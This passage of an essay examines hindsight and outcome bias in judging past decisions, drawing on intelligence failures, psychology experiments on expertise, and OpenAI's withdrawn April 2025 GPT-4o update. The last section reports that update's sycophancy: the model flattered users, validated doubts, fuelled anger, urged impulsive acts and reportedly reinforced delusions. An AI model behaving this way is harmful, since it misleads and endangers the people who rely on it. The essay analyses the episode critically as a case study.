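Davis's own example shows how hard this is. On 6 October 1973, CIA analysts told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that war between Israel and its neighbours Egypt and Syria was unlikely. He had learned from other sources hours earlier that it had begun. The analysts knew that both countries were mobilising, but thought this was either an exercise or a defensive move, because Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would surely not start a war before rebuilding the air force Israel had destroyed in 1967. Sadat planned to hold off Israeli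 aircraft with Soviet missiles instead, and his government deliberately encouraged the belief that Egypt was not ready.

A decade later, the supervisor of the military analysts explained that they had decided not to panic until they saw one particular sign. When it appeared, they waited for another, and then for a third, and by then the war had begun. The chairman of the committee responsible for warnings had been ready to issue one two weeks in a row. Each time, he consulted the CIA's Middle East experts and deferred to them because they knew the region and he had only recently begun to follow it closely.

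Davis calls this the "paradox of expertise". Experts are more committed to their picture of how a country works, so they are slower to accept signs that it no longer applies. He quotes a senior analyst who saw a "nearly perfect correlation" in 1989 between the depth of colleagues' expertise and how long they took to notice what was happening in Eastern Europe.

These stories are a biased sample, though. Davis writes that the experts' picture produces satisfactory judgements most of the time, because most of the time things go on as before. If the same Middle East experts had talked the chairman out of a dozen false alarms in earlier years, nobody would have told stories about it. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) makes the same point about investment advisers who get credit for predicting a crash from people who don't know how many crashes they had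 wrongly predicted. It also notes that American agencies warned of Soviet instability throughout the Cold War's final year and correctly predicted the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, yet the public remembers them as having missed the end of the Cold War.

If Davis is right, domain experts who investigate such a failure may share the analysts' assumptions and so find the mistake more understandable than an outsider would. That might make their verdict fairer, if the assumptions were reasonable at the time, or it might lead them to excuse a bad habit of the profession.

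### The inquiries into Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, but their search teams found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme.

A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Much of its criticism concerned how the analysts had reached those judgements. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. German intelligence handled him and did not let the Americans question him directly, and the CIA did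 not pass on serious doubts about his reliability to policymakers.

The commission also examined a dispute over aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for rockets. But the US Army's conventional weapons specialists, who should have been the best judges of a rocket part, wrongly said the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. Deferring to experts would not have settled the question, because experts in the two relevant fields disagreed.

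In Britain, a committee led by Lord Butler reported in July 2004 that the government's published dossier on Iraq's weapons had made the strongest claims the available intelligence could support and left out warnings about how limited that intelligence was. It also found that later checks had cast doubt on several of the main human sources. Unlike most inquiries into a failure, the committee examined intelligence on other countries too, including Libya, where intelligence work had succeeded.

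The political scientist Robert Jervis criticised these inquiries in *Why Intelligence Fails*, which Riehle (2025) calls a standard work on the subject in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* Jervis argued that the investigators inferred from a wrong answer that the reasoning must have been bad. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995, and had endured years of sanctions that it could apparently have ended by cooperating. The most natural explanation was that it still had something to hide. Jervis thought that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but probably would not have reversed their conclusion. He also complained that the inquiries did not check whether analysts had reasoned the same way when they turned out to be right.

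How much a wrong answer reveals about the reasoning depends on how often good reasoning goes wrong. Suppose that on questions as hard as this one, sound analysis gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and poor analysis does so 40% of the time. A reviewer who starts at even odds and knows only that the answer was wrong should conclude:

P(poor analysis, given a wrong answer) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.67

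That is some evidence of poor analysis, but it leaves a one in three chance that the analysts did their job well. The evidence is weaker than in the earlier deployment team example, where the figure was 83%, because even careful analysts are often wrong, whereas a careful deployment team rarely caused harm.

However, the investigators had much more evidence than the outcome alone. A reviewer reading the file in October 2002 could have noticed that a major claim depended on Curveball, whom no American analyst had questioned. They could also have seen that the government's own centrifuge specialists disagreed about the tubes, and that analysts tended to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. Even if soldiers had found mobile laboratories in 2003, Curveball would still have been a badly checked source. The commission blamed analysts for failing to tell policymakers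 how little good intelligence they had and how much they were assuming, not for suspecting that Iraq had kept its weapons.

Jervis agreed that analysts had made mistakes, so the disagreement is mostly about whether these faults were unusual and whether they explain the wrong answer. An inquiry that starts from a failure can't easily settle this, because its investigators read the file looking for a cause. The supervisors in Rotterdam found more faults in a trainee's reasoning when the patient got worse, even though the reasoning was identical. The faults in the Iraq files were real, but nobody can tell from those files alone how many successful estimates had the same faults.

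### Grading analysis by written standards

To find out how common such faults are, someone has to grade estimates that nobody has complained about, as American agencies now do. After inquiries into the September 2001 attacks and the Iraq estimates, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required regular evaluation of intelligence analysis. A later directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, requires analysts to describe how credible their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives, among other things. A reviewer who had applied those four standards to the Iraq estimates would have found many of the faults that the commission found, without knowing what the search teams would discover.

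According to Riehle, a former American counterintelligence analyst, a group in the office of the Director of National Intelligence draws a random sample of reports from all the agencies each year for grading. Two graders separately score each report from 0 to 3 on every tradecraft standard except the one on accuracy, then agree on a score, which a third grader reviews. They leave out accuracy because it is so difficult to establish whether a judgement was accurate.

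The random sample matters as much as the standards, because it means these graders mostly see ordinary reports that did not lead to a scandal. However, they grade after publication, and the procedure Riehle describes has no step to hide later events from them. Even though accuracy is not part of the score, a grader who knows that a forecast failed may still find its argument less logical.

The graders could apply the accuracy standard without knowing what happened. Its full wording requires the most accurate judgement possible "based on the information available and known information gaps", which is close to the definition of a fair judgement of a past decision. The graders leave the standard out because they take it to mean whether the forecast came true.

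The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the American military, has a similar process but reports scores only in aggregate, to avoid passing judgment on individual analysts. It deliberately chooses graders from a different division than the one that wrote the report, so they may know little about the subject. In effect, the agency assumes that people trained in the standards can judge the quality of an argument without being experts in its subject. Nobody seems to have tested whether these graders are less swayed by later events than subject experts would be.

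Riehle also reports several criticisms of grading by standards. Tim van Gelder warns that a tired or bored grader may tick boxes for superficial signs of quality. Josh Kerbel thinks that the standards discourage creative thinking. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman found that grades for the same standards can vary widely unless graders have trained together. The office trains its graders for this reason, though Riehle doubts that training can fully overcome differences in background. The two graders settle on a single score, so the final figures don't show how far apart they were at first, and a report that scores well may still be wrong.

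### Checking whether forecasts came true

The obvious alternative is to count how often analysts were right, which agencies have tried since the 1950s. In 1951, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and found that 25 had proved correct, 3 were incorrect and 8 were "not yet proved incorrect". The success rate is 69% if the undecided eight count as wrong and 89% if they are excluded. Neither figure includes the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 or North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, because the committee had not forecast them. The committee also admitted that it had sometimes worded its judgements vaguely enough to leave a wide margin for error.

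Vague wording leaves more room for hindsight bias. Mandel and Tetlock describe how Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote American national estimates, asked his colleagues in the 1950s what they meant by a "serious possibility" of a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance. A reader looking back could take the phrase as a clear warning if the invasion had happened, or as sensible caution if it hadn't. Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, later tried to work out how often the estimates had been right and concluded that it was impossible.

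More recent attempts have got further. Mandel and Alan Barnes studied forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East and Africa, and had two outside experts record what happened. Of the forecasts, 5% were false negatives and 7% false positives, but only 80% were worded clearly enough to judge. In a review published in 2016, American evaluators judged 87% of the forecasts across the agencies accurate, compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. They also found 45% of judgements unclear.

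Even a clear forecast can look wrong if it leads people to prevent what it predicted. Riehle cites what General Martin Herem, the commander of Estonia's armed forces, told his intelligence chief in 2018. If the chief warned of an attack, Estonia would mobilise, and if that deterred the attack, people would say the warning was false. If the chief gave no warning and the attack came, that would be a failure too. Reviewers will usually have the same problem judging a precaution that worked, because they can't observe the harm it prevented.

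Some agencies also ask whether an estimate influenced anyone's decision, which makes analysts answerable for their readers' behaviour as well as their own. In October 1990, an American national estimate forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within a year and that severe ethnic violence would follow. Riehle thinks it would have scored well against most of the later standards, and events proved it right, but it had little effect on American policy. This was partly because officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union and the estimate gave them little to act on. In addition, Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and were reluctant to accept its conclusions.

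## When knowledge of a field weakens hindsight bias and when it strengthens it

Heuer expected hindsight bias to be stronger in intelligence professionals than in students. Psychologists have tested whether knowing a subject well reduces the bias in fields such as baseball, poker, forensic psychiatry and law. Some found that it did, some that it made the bias worse, and some that it made no difference. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether people were recalling their own forecasts or judging what someone could have foreseen.

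### Two meta-analyses that disagree

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found that familiarity with a task affected the size of the bias. The overall bias was small, with a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the estimates people gave. They calculated that it might change the decisions of at most 7–27% of people, and in some conditions nobody's.

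Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, report that Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a smaller bias on familiar tasks, with a fairly large correlation of 0.42 for familiarity. But Christensen-Szalanski and Willham classed whole studies as familiar or unfamiliar, so the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways. Almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, produce unusually large hindsight effects, and few people are experts on them. If the unfamiliar studies used more of these questions, part of the apparent benefit of expertise came from the type of question.

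Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 estimates of the effect from 95 studies. The average was 0.39 standard deviations, close to the earlier analysis's average, which converts to about 0.35. But according to Roese and Vohs, the 2004 analysis found no relation between expertise and the bias. They note that it defined expertise more tightly than the earlier one, and they call the evidence as a whole mixed. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, think even that definition was too loose, because it counted physicians as experts on any diagnostic task, though some physicians rarely diagnose anyone.

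### Recalling a forecast and judging without one

Researchers measure hindsight bias in two main ways. In a memory design, people make a forecast, learn what happened and then try to recall the forecast, as in the study of Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow. In a hypothetical design, people who already know the outcome say what they would have estimated without knowing it. Review board members nearly always resemble people in the hypothetical design, because they made no forecast about the decision they are judging.

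Expertise most clearly helps people remember their own earlier predictions. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which expert and novice baseball players swung real bats at a ball projected on a screen. After each swing, they marked where they thought the ball would land, saw where it went, and then tried to mark their original prediction again. The experts showed less hindsight bias than the novices over dozens of swings.

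In the first experiment of *Domain Knowledge and Hindsight Bias among Poker Players*, Calvillo and Rutchick (2013) found that players who rated themselves as more expert showed less bias. In the second, they tested players' knowledge of poker and compared two designs. Players who knew more showed less bias when they recalled their own predictions, but the researchers found no relation between knowledge and bias when players had to imagine what they would have predicted.

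*The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias* (Knoll and Arkes, 2016) found that knowledge made the bias worse. Participants read an essay about either baseball or dogs, then answered questions about the baseball essay. Those who had read it were told to answer as if they had not. The more they knew about baseball, as measured by a quiz on its rules and terms, the less able they were to ignore what they had read.

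One explanation is that people who understand baseball learn more from an essay about it, so they have more to ignore afterwards. People who don't know the rules may look unbiased because they forget most of it. If so, a domain expert who reads an incident report will also learn more that the decision makers couldn't have known.

In their second experiment, Knoll and Arkes asked people to rank five topics by how much they knew about them. People showed more hindsight bias on the topics they knew more about, and more often felt that they had known the answer. In the third, the researchers tried to make people believe that they were experts, but this changed neither the feeling nor the bias. Knoll and Arkes conclude that the extra bias comes from a feeling of knowing that probably requires real expertise.

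### Forensic professionals and a warning

Weber and colleagues found the strongest evidence that expertise can help in a hypothetical design. They recruited 52 first-year psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who regularly worked with offenders, mostly in Switzerland and Germany. Everyone read half a page about a young man who had served his sentence for murdering his mother and seemed to be at fairly low risk of further violence. They rated his risk of reoffending at the time of his release from 0 to 100.

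The researchers told one group nothing more and told another that he had gone on to commit a violent offence. A third group also learned of the offence, but read an instruction to ignore it because nobody could have known about it when assessing him.

| Group | No outcome | Told of the offence | Told, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57.4 | 78.5 | 63.9 |
| Professionals | 44.6 | 49.7 | 45.2 |

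Weber and colleagues conclude that the students showed hindsight bias and the professionals did not. After they adjusted for gender, learning of the offence raised the students' ratings by 22 points and the professionals' by 5. However, they analysed the groups separately and did not test whether the increases differed. The difference is about 17 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points based on their standard errors, so it falls just short of conventional significance. The effect on the professionals' ratings could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 20.

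The warning to ignore the outcome also complicates the result. A test of hindsight bias like Fischhoff's depends on such a warning, because without it, students who learned that the man had reoffended may have assumed they were supposed to use that information. With the warning, they rated the man only 6 points higher than students who hadn't learned of the offence, a difference that could be chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that novices can follow a clear instruction given at the moment of judgement, at least in a short case, than that professionals don't need one.

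The professionals may have had other advantages. About 85% of them said they were aware of cognitive bias in forensic work, compared with 37% of the students, and some may have guessed the study's purpose. They were also older and better educated. About half had six years' experience or less, so long service alone probably doesn't explain the result. Weber and colleagues suggest that forensic professionals benefit from specific training and from the scrutiny of colleagues, lawyers and judges. They cite an earlier study by LeBourgeois and colleagues, in which psychiatrists with forensic training were less prone to hindsight bias than those without it.

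### Knowledge leaves fewer gaps for the outcome to fill

Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage tested an explanation of why knowledge might protect people from hindsight bias. Their model, RAFT, covers choices between two options and assumes that people who can't remember a choice work it out again from what they know. By then, learning the outcome has filled some gaps in their knowledge.

They illustrate it with a colleague, Peter, who bet that Al Gore would beat George W. Bush in the 2000 American presidential election. In the model, Peter compares the candidates on one clue at a time, starting with the clue he trusts most, and stops at the first that favours either candidate. He doesn't know which candidate voters associate with a strong economy. He thinks Gore lacks charisma but doesn't know whether Bush does. Neither is a sitting president. The last clue is membership in the party in power,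 which favours Gore, so Peter picks him.

Then Bush wins and Peter forgets his bet. He tries to reconstruct it by going through the same clues, but Bush's victory has led him to assume that Bush has charisma. That clue comes earlier on the list and now favours Bush, so Peter stops there and wrongly remembers betting on Bush. If he had known from the start that Bush lacked charisma, he would not have had to infer this clue from the result, and he would probably have remembered his bet correctly.

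To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated people who had to say which of two German cities was larger, using eight clues such as whether a city had a football team in the top league. After the simulated people learned the right answer, each missing fact had a 10% chance of changing to fit it. The researchers measured bias by comparing the share of questions people had answered correctly with the share they later "remembered" answering correctly:

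bias = 100 × (remembered accuracy − original accuracy) / (100 − original accuracy)

Someone who got 70% of the questions right but remembered getting 80% right would have a hindsight bias of 33%, because memory had in effect corrected a third of the mistakes. Simulated people who knew 30% of the facts had a bias of 34%, and those who knew 90% had a bias of 5%. The people who knew little originally guessed on about a third of the questions. After learning the answers, they guessed on only about a fifth, because the answers gave them clues they had lacked.

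This shows that the model can explain why the bias is smaller on familiar tasks, but it isn't independent evidence that knowledge has this effect. The researchers assumed that learning the outcome changes only the facts a person is missing, so people missing fewer facts were bound to be less affected. Earlier experiments with real people provide better support. After participants learned the right answer, their memories of the clues shifted towards it. The model used the clues they remembered to predict what they would recall about their choices, and it was correct in 84% of cases in one experiment and 70% in another.

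More worryingly, false knowledge can reduce hindsight bias too in the simulation, since a person who is sure of something untrue has no gap there either. Liaw and colleagues similarly suggest that senior doctors may change their opinions less because they are more confident in them. A reviewer who isn't swayed by the outcome may therefore know the field well or just be stubborn, and we can't tell which from the size of the bias alone.

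RAFT describes how people remember their own choices. To apply it to reviewers, we must also assume that they imagine what they would have thought in the same way, by going through the clues. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that it might apply to historians, using the explorer Robert F. Scott as an example. Scott and his four companions died on their way back from the South Pole in 1912. The historian Roland Huntford later criticised many of Scott's decisions and asked why the expedition was so unprepared for the cold. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist, compared the expedition's weather records with 17 years of data from modern weather stations and concluded that the party had met an extremely rare cold spell. In her view, the plan would have worked in a normal year.

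Knowing the usual temperatures may have kept Solomon from thinking the deaths were foreseeable. Hertwig and colleagues admit that this is speculation, and Solomon could also be wrong about Scott. But the case shows that knowledge like Solomon's would help a reviewer most. Knowing how often such cold occurs is more useful for judging Scott's foresight than knowing how to pull a sledge.

### Knowledge also makes better stories

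Experts know more facts than novices, and *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) explains that they also understand how events in their field cause one another. An expert firefighter thinks about what led to a fire and what might follow, while a novice pays more attention to its colour and heat. Thinking about causes and consequences helps people put out fires, but it may make a past fire seem inevitable.

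According to Roese and Vohs, the better the story people can tell about how something happened, the greater their hindsight bias. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation for the surprise. An expert is more likely to find one. A lay reader of an accident report might think the crash was a strange piece of bad luck, while an engineer sees how one failure led to the next. The engineer may be right about the cause and still overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen it.

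Hindsight bias also depends on how easily people can explain the outcome. In several studies, people who had to think of two reasons for what happened showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of ten. Ten reasons are hard to find, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was less predictable. Experts usually find reasons more easily, and Musch and Wagner argued in 2007 that experts may mistake this ease for foresight.

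Roese and Vohs therefore suggest that expertise could have opposite effects on two parts of hindsight bias, reducing errors in remembering a forecast while making people more inclined to think they would have seen the event coming. They present this as a hypothesis, but the poker and baseball results fit it fairly well. A board depends much more on judging whether an event was foreseeable than on remembering forecasts, so experts' better memory is little help to it.

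Being right can also inflate people's confidence in how they reached an answer. In an experiment by Bradfield and Wells, participants watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those told they had guessed correctly were more likely to say they had paid close attention and that the evidence had supported their guess. They also rated themselves as better judges of other people in general. An expert who correctly predicted a failure might similarly overrate how clear the warning signs had been.

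Reviewers' general beliefs can matter too. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) surveyed insolvency professionals, mostly lawyers, accountants and others who investigate failed companies. In their second experiment, learning that a company had gone bankrupt raised the perceived likelihood of bankruptcy by 12 percentage points among those with a strong belief in free will and by about 4 points among those with a weak one. Belief in free will had no such effect when the company survived. Strohmaier and colleagues think that people who believe strongly in free will are more inclined to blame, and so look for reasons why the director should have known better. The survey only measured belief in free will, so a related trait might explain the difference.

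### Judges and insolvency professionals

Judges offer a useful comparison because they evaluate other people's conduct professionally, usually without expertise in the activity that went wrong. They must also decide what a defendant could have foreseen, a judgment that hindsight distorts in lay people. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked members of the public about precautions against a flood. As Strohmaier and colleagues describe it, participants who knew that a flood had followed thought the precautions insufficient, while those who didn't know thought them largely appropriate.

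There is little evidence that judges resist hindsight bias better than lay people. Strohmaier and colleagues report that Hastie and Viscusi found in 1998 that judges were less affected by it than people acting as jurors. They also cite 2005 work by Wistrich and colleagues, in which judges ignored what a police search had found when deciding whether the police had had good enough reason to carry it out. That specific legal question has established rules, which may have made it easier to set the result aside.

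Judges seem to find it harder to avoid hindsight bias when they assess negligence. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan in which 84 German judges read a criminal case with or without the harm that followed. Those who knew of the harm thought it had been more foreseeable and more often found the defendant negligent. The judges were 31 on average and had one to eight years of trial experience, so the result may not apply to senior judges. The experiment also had no lay group, so it can't show whether judges were less biased than other people.

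Hindsight bias may also be harder to reduce in judges. Weber and colleagues cite a systematic review, *Hindsight bias and law*, as evidence that measures to reduce the bias work on people acting as jurors but not on judges. The judges studied might have been less biased to begin with, or more confident that they had already disregarded the outcome.

Strohmaier and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,729 insolvency professionals, who know their field and also have experience investigating it. They had about 21 years' experience on average. Everyone read about a new chief executive with a risky plan to save a struggling company. In the second experiment, some then read that the company had gone bankrupt, some that the plan had saved it, and some nothing about the result.

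| Second experiment | Company saved | No ending | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the plan (1 to 7, higher is worse) | 2.53 | 3.63 | 4.46 |
| Estimated chance of bankruptcy | not reported | 34.0% | 41.9% |
| Estimated chance of rescue | 30.7% | 23.7% | not reported |

These professionals showed both biases, but the biases differed in size. The rise of about 8 percentage points in the estimated chance of bankruptcy is modest. By the earlier formula for how far an outcome should move an estimate, that rise would be reasonable for someone whose uncertainty about the risk had a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is plausible for a short business case. The outcome gap in ratings of the plan was 1.93 points on a seven-point scale, or about one and a half standard deviations. In the first experiment, bankruptcy raised the estimated chance of failure by only 3.6 percentage points,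 from 48.5% to 52.1%, but made the rating of the plan 1.36 points worse on an 11-point scale.

Even if knowledge of a field reduces hindsight bias, reviewers can estimate the odds fairly well and still judge the decision by its result.

### Familiar cases and new ones

Larrick and Feiler, drawing on work by Shanteau, Kahneman, Klein and other psychologists, say that experience produces skill only under two conditions. The task must be predictable, so that the same signs tend to lead to the same results, and people must get prompt and clear feedback on their judgements.

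Roese and Vohs think that whether expertise reduces hindsight bias depends on how clear and frequent the feedback is. Weather forecasters get feedback that is both clear and frequent, because they make predictions every day and know within a day whether it rained. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, whereas people in general are right only about 70% of the time when they feel 90% sure. Clinical psychologists may never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and political forecasters wait a long time for ambiguous results. Both groups do only slightly better than novices.

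Skill can also depend on the exact question. A financial analyst can value a company well and still be unable to predict changes in its share price. Similarly, a surgeon may operate very well without being good at estimating how often an operation goes wrong, and a reviewer needs that estimate to judge a past decision.

These conditions suggest a prediction. Experts should have an advantage over novices when they review familiar cases with known base rates, meaning known frequencies of good and bad results, but should gain little when a case is rare or new. The formula for updating an estimate shows why. It says that learning that something happened should move an estimate from m to m + s²/m, where s is the person's uncertainty about the true risk. Suppose two reviewers both think that an operation kills 8% of patients:

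- One has seen the records of thousands of operations, so s is only 1 point. A death should move this reviewer's estimate to 8.1%.
- The other is unsure and has an s of 8 points. A death should move this reviewer's estimate to 16%.

The first reviewer has almost no reason to change the estimate, and a number learned from records is easy to check. If the operation is new, both reviewers have an s of about 8 points and the expert loses the advantage. The expert may do worse, because expertise still makes it easier to explain why the patient was bound to die.

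The Dutch emergency physicians' estimates give the prediction some support. In the headache case, they estimated almost the same risk whatever the outcome, apparently because they all knew that the bad outcome was rare. But in the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome roughly doubled their estimate, although they must see such patients constantly. Larrick and Feiler point out that emergency doctors usually see only the immediate result of their treatment, and that the patients who come back are not a representative sample. Familiarity without good feedback may therefore not be enough to weaken hindsight bias. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction directly by giving the same experts and novices both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

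The forensic result is harder to explain, because psychiatrists who assess offenders also get slow and incomplete feedback. They may have learned the frequencies from others. Larrick and Feiler stress that a profession can collect results that no member could observe alone and teach them to newcomers. A reviewer could therefore know a base rate without decades of practice, if someone has recorded how often similar decisions turned out well, including the ones nobody investigated.

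## AI decisions already reviewed after the fact

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures outcome bias or hindsight bias in judgements of AI companies' decisions, let alone one that compares experts with novices. The nearest study may be *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which examines how people react when algorithms cause harm. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital whose AI system classed an emergency patient called Taylor as non-critical and asked Taylor to wait. The researchers varied whether the case involved gender or race discrimination and whether it involved a heart attack or kidney failure, then asked how much control the developer had over the system's decision. Because the experiment compared only harmful outcomes, it did not measure outcome bias. That would require a version in which Taylor waits and comes to no harm, and a question about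 whether releasing the system had been a good decision.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) uses research on both biases to explain how people's trust in an automated system changes as they use it. But someone who trusts a machine less after it fails is judging the machine, and the failure is good evidence about it.

Some AI researchers take hindsight bias seriously in their own work. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of errors in chatbot answers, the analysts rated the answers themselves before interpreting the evaluators' feedback, to keep hindsight from affecting their interpretation. *When is using AI the rational choice* (2025) warns that the bias would probably distort experts' views of how well they had handled past cases. Neither the precaution nor the warning shows how strong the bias is when people review AI decisions.

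The evidence on AI decisions consists of a few published reviews, nearly all by people who work in the field. The reviews show what the reviewers knew and which facts they relied on, but not how they would have judged the same decision if the outcome had been different.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In it, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term user feedback, according to the copy on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

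The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more detailed. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

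OpenAI describes what it knew before the launch as well as what it found out later, so a reader can separate the two.

| Subject | Known before launch | Learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Scores generally looked good, including on behaviour | The tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Trial with users | The small number who tried the model seemed to like it | The trial did not measure the right things to reveal sycophancy |
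| Expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | Their unease had pointed to a real problem |
| Training | Each change looked beneficial by itself, including a new reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up | The changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check |
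| Sycophancy as a risk | Staff had discussed it for a while and the company's published rules discouraged it, but no launch test measured it | The updated model was noticeably sycophantic in ordinary use |

OpenAI concluded that launching the update was "the wrong call". It reached that verdict after the withdrawal, so the middle column alone may not support it.

There is a reasonable case for launching the update. Every formal check was favourable, and the only evidence against it was a feeling that some testers had but could not explain precisely. A company that held back an update whenever a tester disliked its tone might never release one. OpenAI could also reverse the update quickly, and did.

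The weakness in that case is that the trial with users could hardly have caught the problem. It recorded which answers people preferred, how they used the model, and whether they gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do well on these measures. Only the testers were in a position to notice the sycophancy.

Some made-up numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that OpenAI had put the chance of the update being noticeably sycophantic at 10%. Suppose also that a sycophantic model does well in a user trial 90% of the time and a balanced one 80% of the time. Then the favourable trial should not have reassured anyone:

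P(sycophantic, given a good trial) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.11

If testers feel that something is off with 60% of sycophantic models and 20% of balanced ones, their unease raises the probability much more:

P(sycophantic, given a good trial and uneasy testers) = (0.11 × 0.6) / (0.11 × 0.6 + 0.89 × 0.2) = 0.27

At 27%, waiting would make sense if a bad launch did more than about four times as much harm as a delay, assuming further testing would have found the problem. It seems likely that a bad launch would be that much worse for a product with 500 million weekly users, when the alternative was to keep the existing model for another week or two.

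However, the answer depends on how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates. If they feel uneasy about half of them, the probability rises only from 11% to 13%, and launching looks much more sensible. This was one of five major updates to the model in about a year, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had doubts about the others, so nobody outside the company can tell whether overruling them was a bad decision or a sensible one that went wrong.

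OpenAI's lack of a launch test for sycophancy is an easier fault to judge. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy, discouraged it in its own rules, and was adding a reward for answers that users approved of. It also had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the launch process. A reviewer could have pointed out the missing test the day before the release, and it would have been a fault even if the update had gone well.

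OpenAI also seems to have reinterpreted its testers' comments in hindsight. Before the launch, they had said that the model felt slightly off. Afterwards, the company wrote that they had been "hinting at something important" and had picked up on a blind spot in its other measurements. That may be true, but Fischhoff's readers also found details more relevant when those details fitted the outcome they had been given, and a comment about tone fits an outcome involving flattery very well. The testers' original notes would be better evidence than the company's later summary.

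In response to the review, OpenAI said that it would treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and the trial with users looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy test fixes the gap that was visible beforehand. The decision to give testers' impressions more weight rests on a single case in which they were right. It may still be a good rule, but OpenAI would need to count false alarms as well to know its drawbacks.

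### The same launch without complaints

If the update had been a little less sycophantic, users might have enjoyed it and the testers' unease might have been forgotten. There would probably have been no review, because OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update and had not planned to draw attention to it. Any internal note would have recorded that the tests were good, users liked the model, and management had correctly overruled some vague doubts about tone. OpenAI would still have had no test for sycophancy. The next time testers felt uneasy, someone could have cited this launch as a reason to go ahead, much as NASA's managers cited earlier flights that had survived foam strikes.

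The outcome has also changed since the first reviews. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, an outside critique, called OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin" and cited press accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It added that this had been happening for some time and that the April update made it much worse. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reviewed the episode again, prompted by a newspaper article about people who had spiralled after talking to a chatbot. It described the harms and compared OpenAI's statements with its actions.

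Someone reviewing the launch in July therefore knew of a worse outcome than someone reviewing it in early May, although the records of the decision were the same. The July reviewer should count these accounts against the launch only so far as the update caused the harm and OpenAI could have foreseen it, and some of the harm came before the update. If the experiments in medicine are any guide, reviewers would find it hard to separate the harm that should count from the harm that shouldn't. The accounts are still good evidence of how many people rely on ChatGPT for personal advice. OpenAI says it was slow to recognise this use and had not made it a primary focus.

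OpenAI judged itself more harshly than Heuer would have predicted, since he expected analysts to be too lenient about their own work. But a public apology isn't quite the same as a private judgement. The software developer Willison (2025) criticised the first post as relatively thin and compared the second to a good report on a computer outage. A company under such criticism has a reason to admit a mistake, and this one was fairly easy to admit because OpenAI had already fixed it.

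The table above would make a good vignette experiment. Researchers could show AI safety staff and students the middle column, tell some that OpenAI withdrew the update and others that users were happy with it, and ask everyone to rate the decision to launch.

### An arrangement that had caused no known trouble

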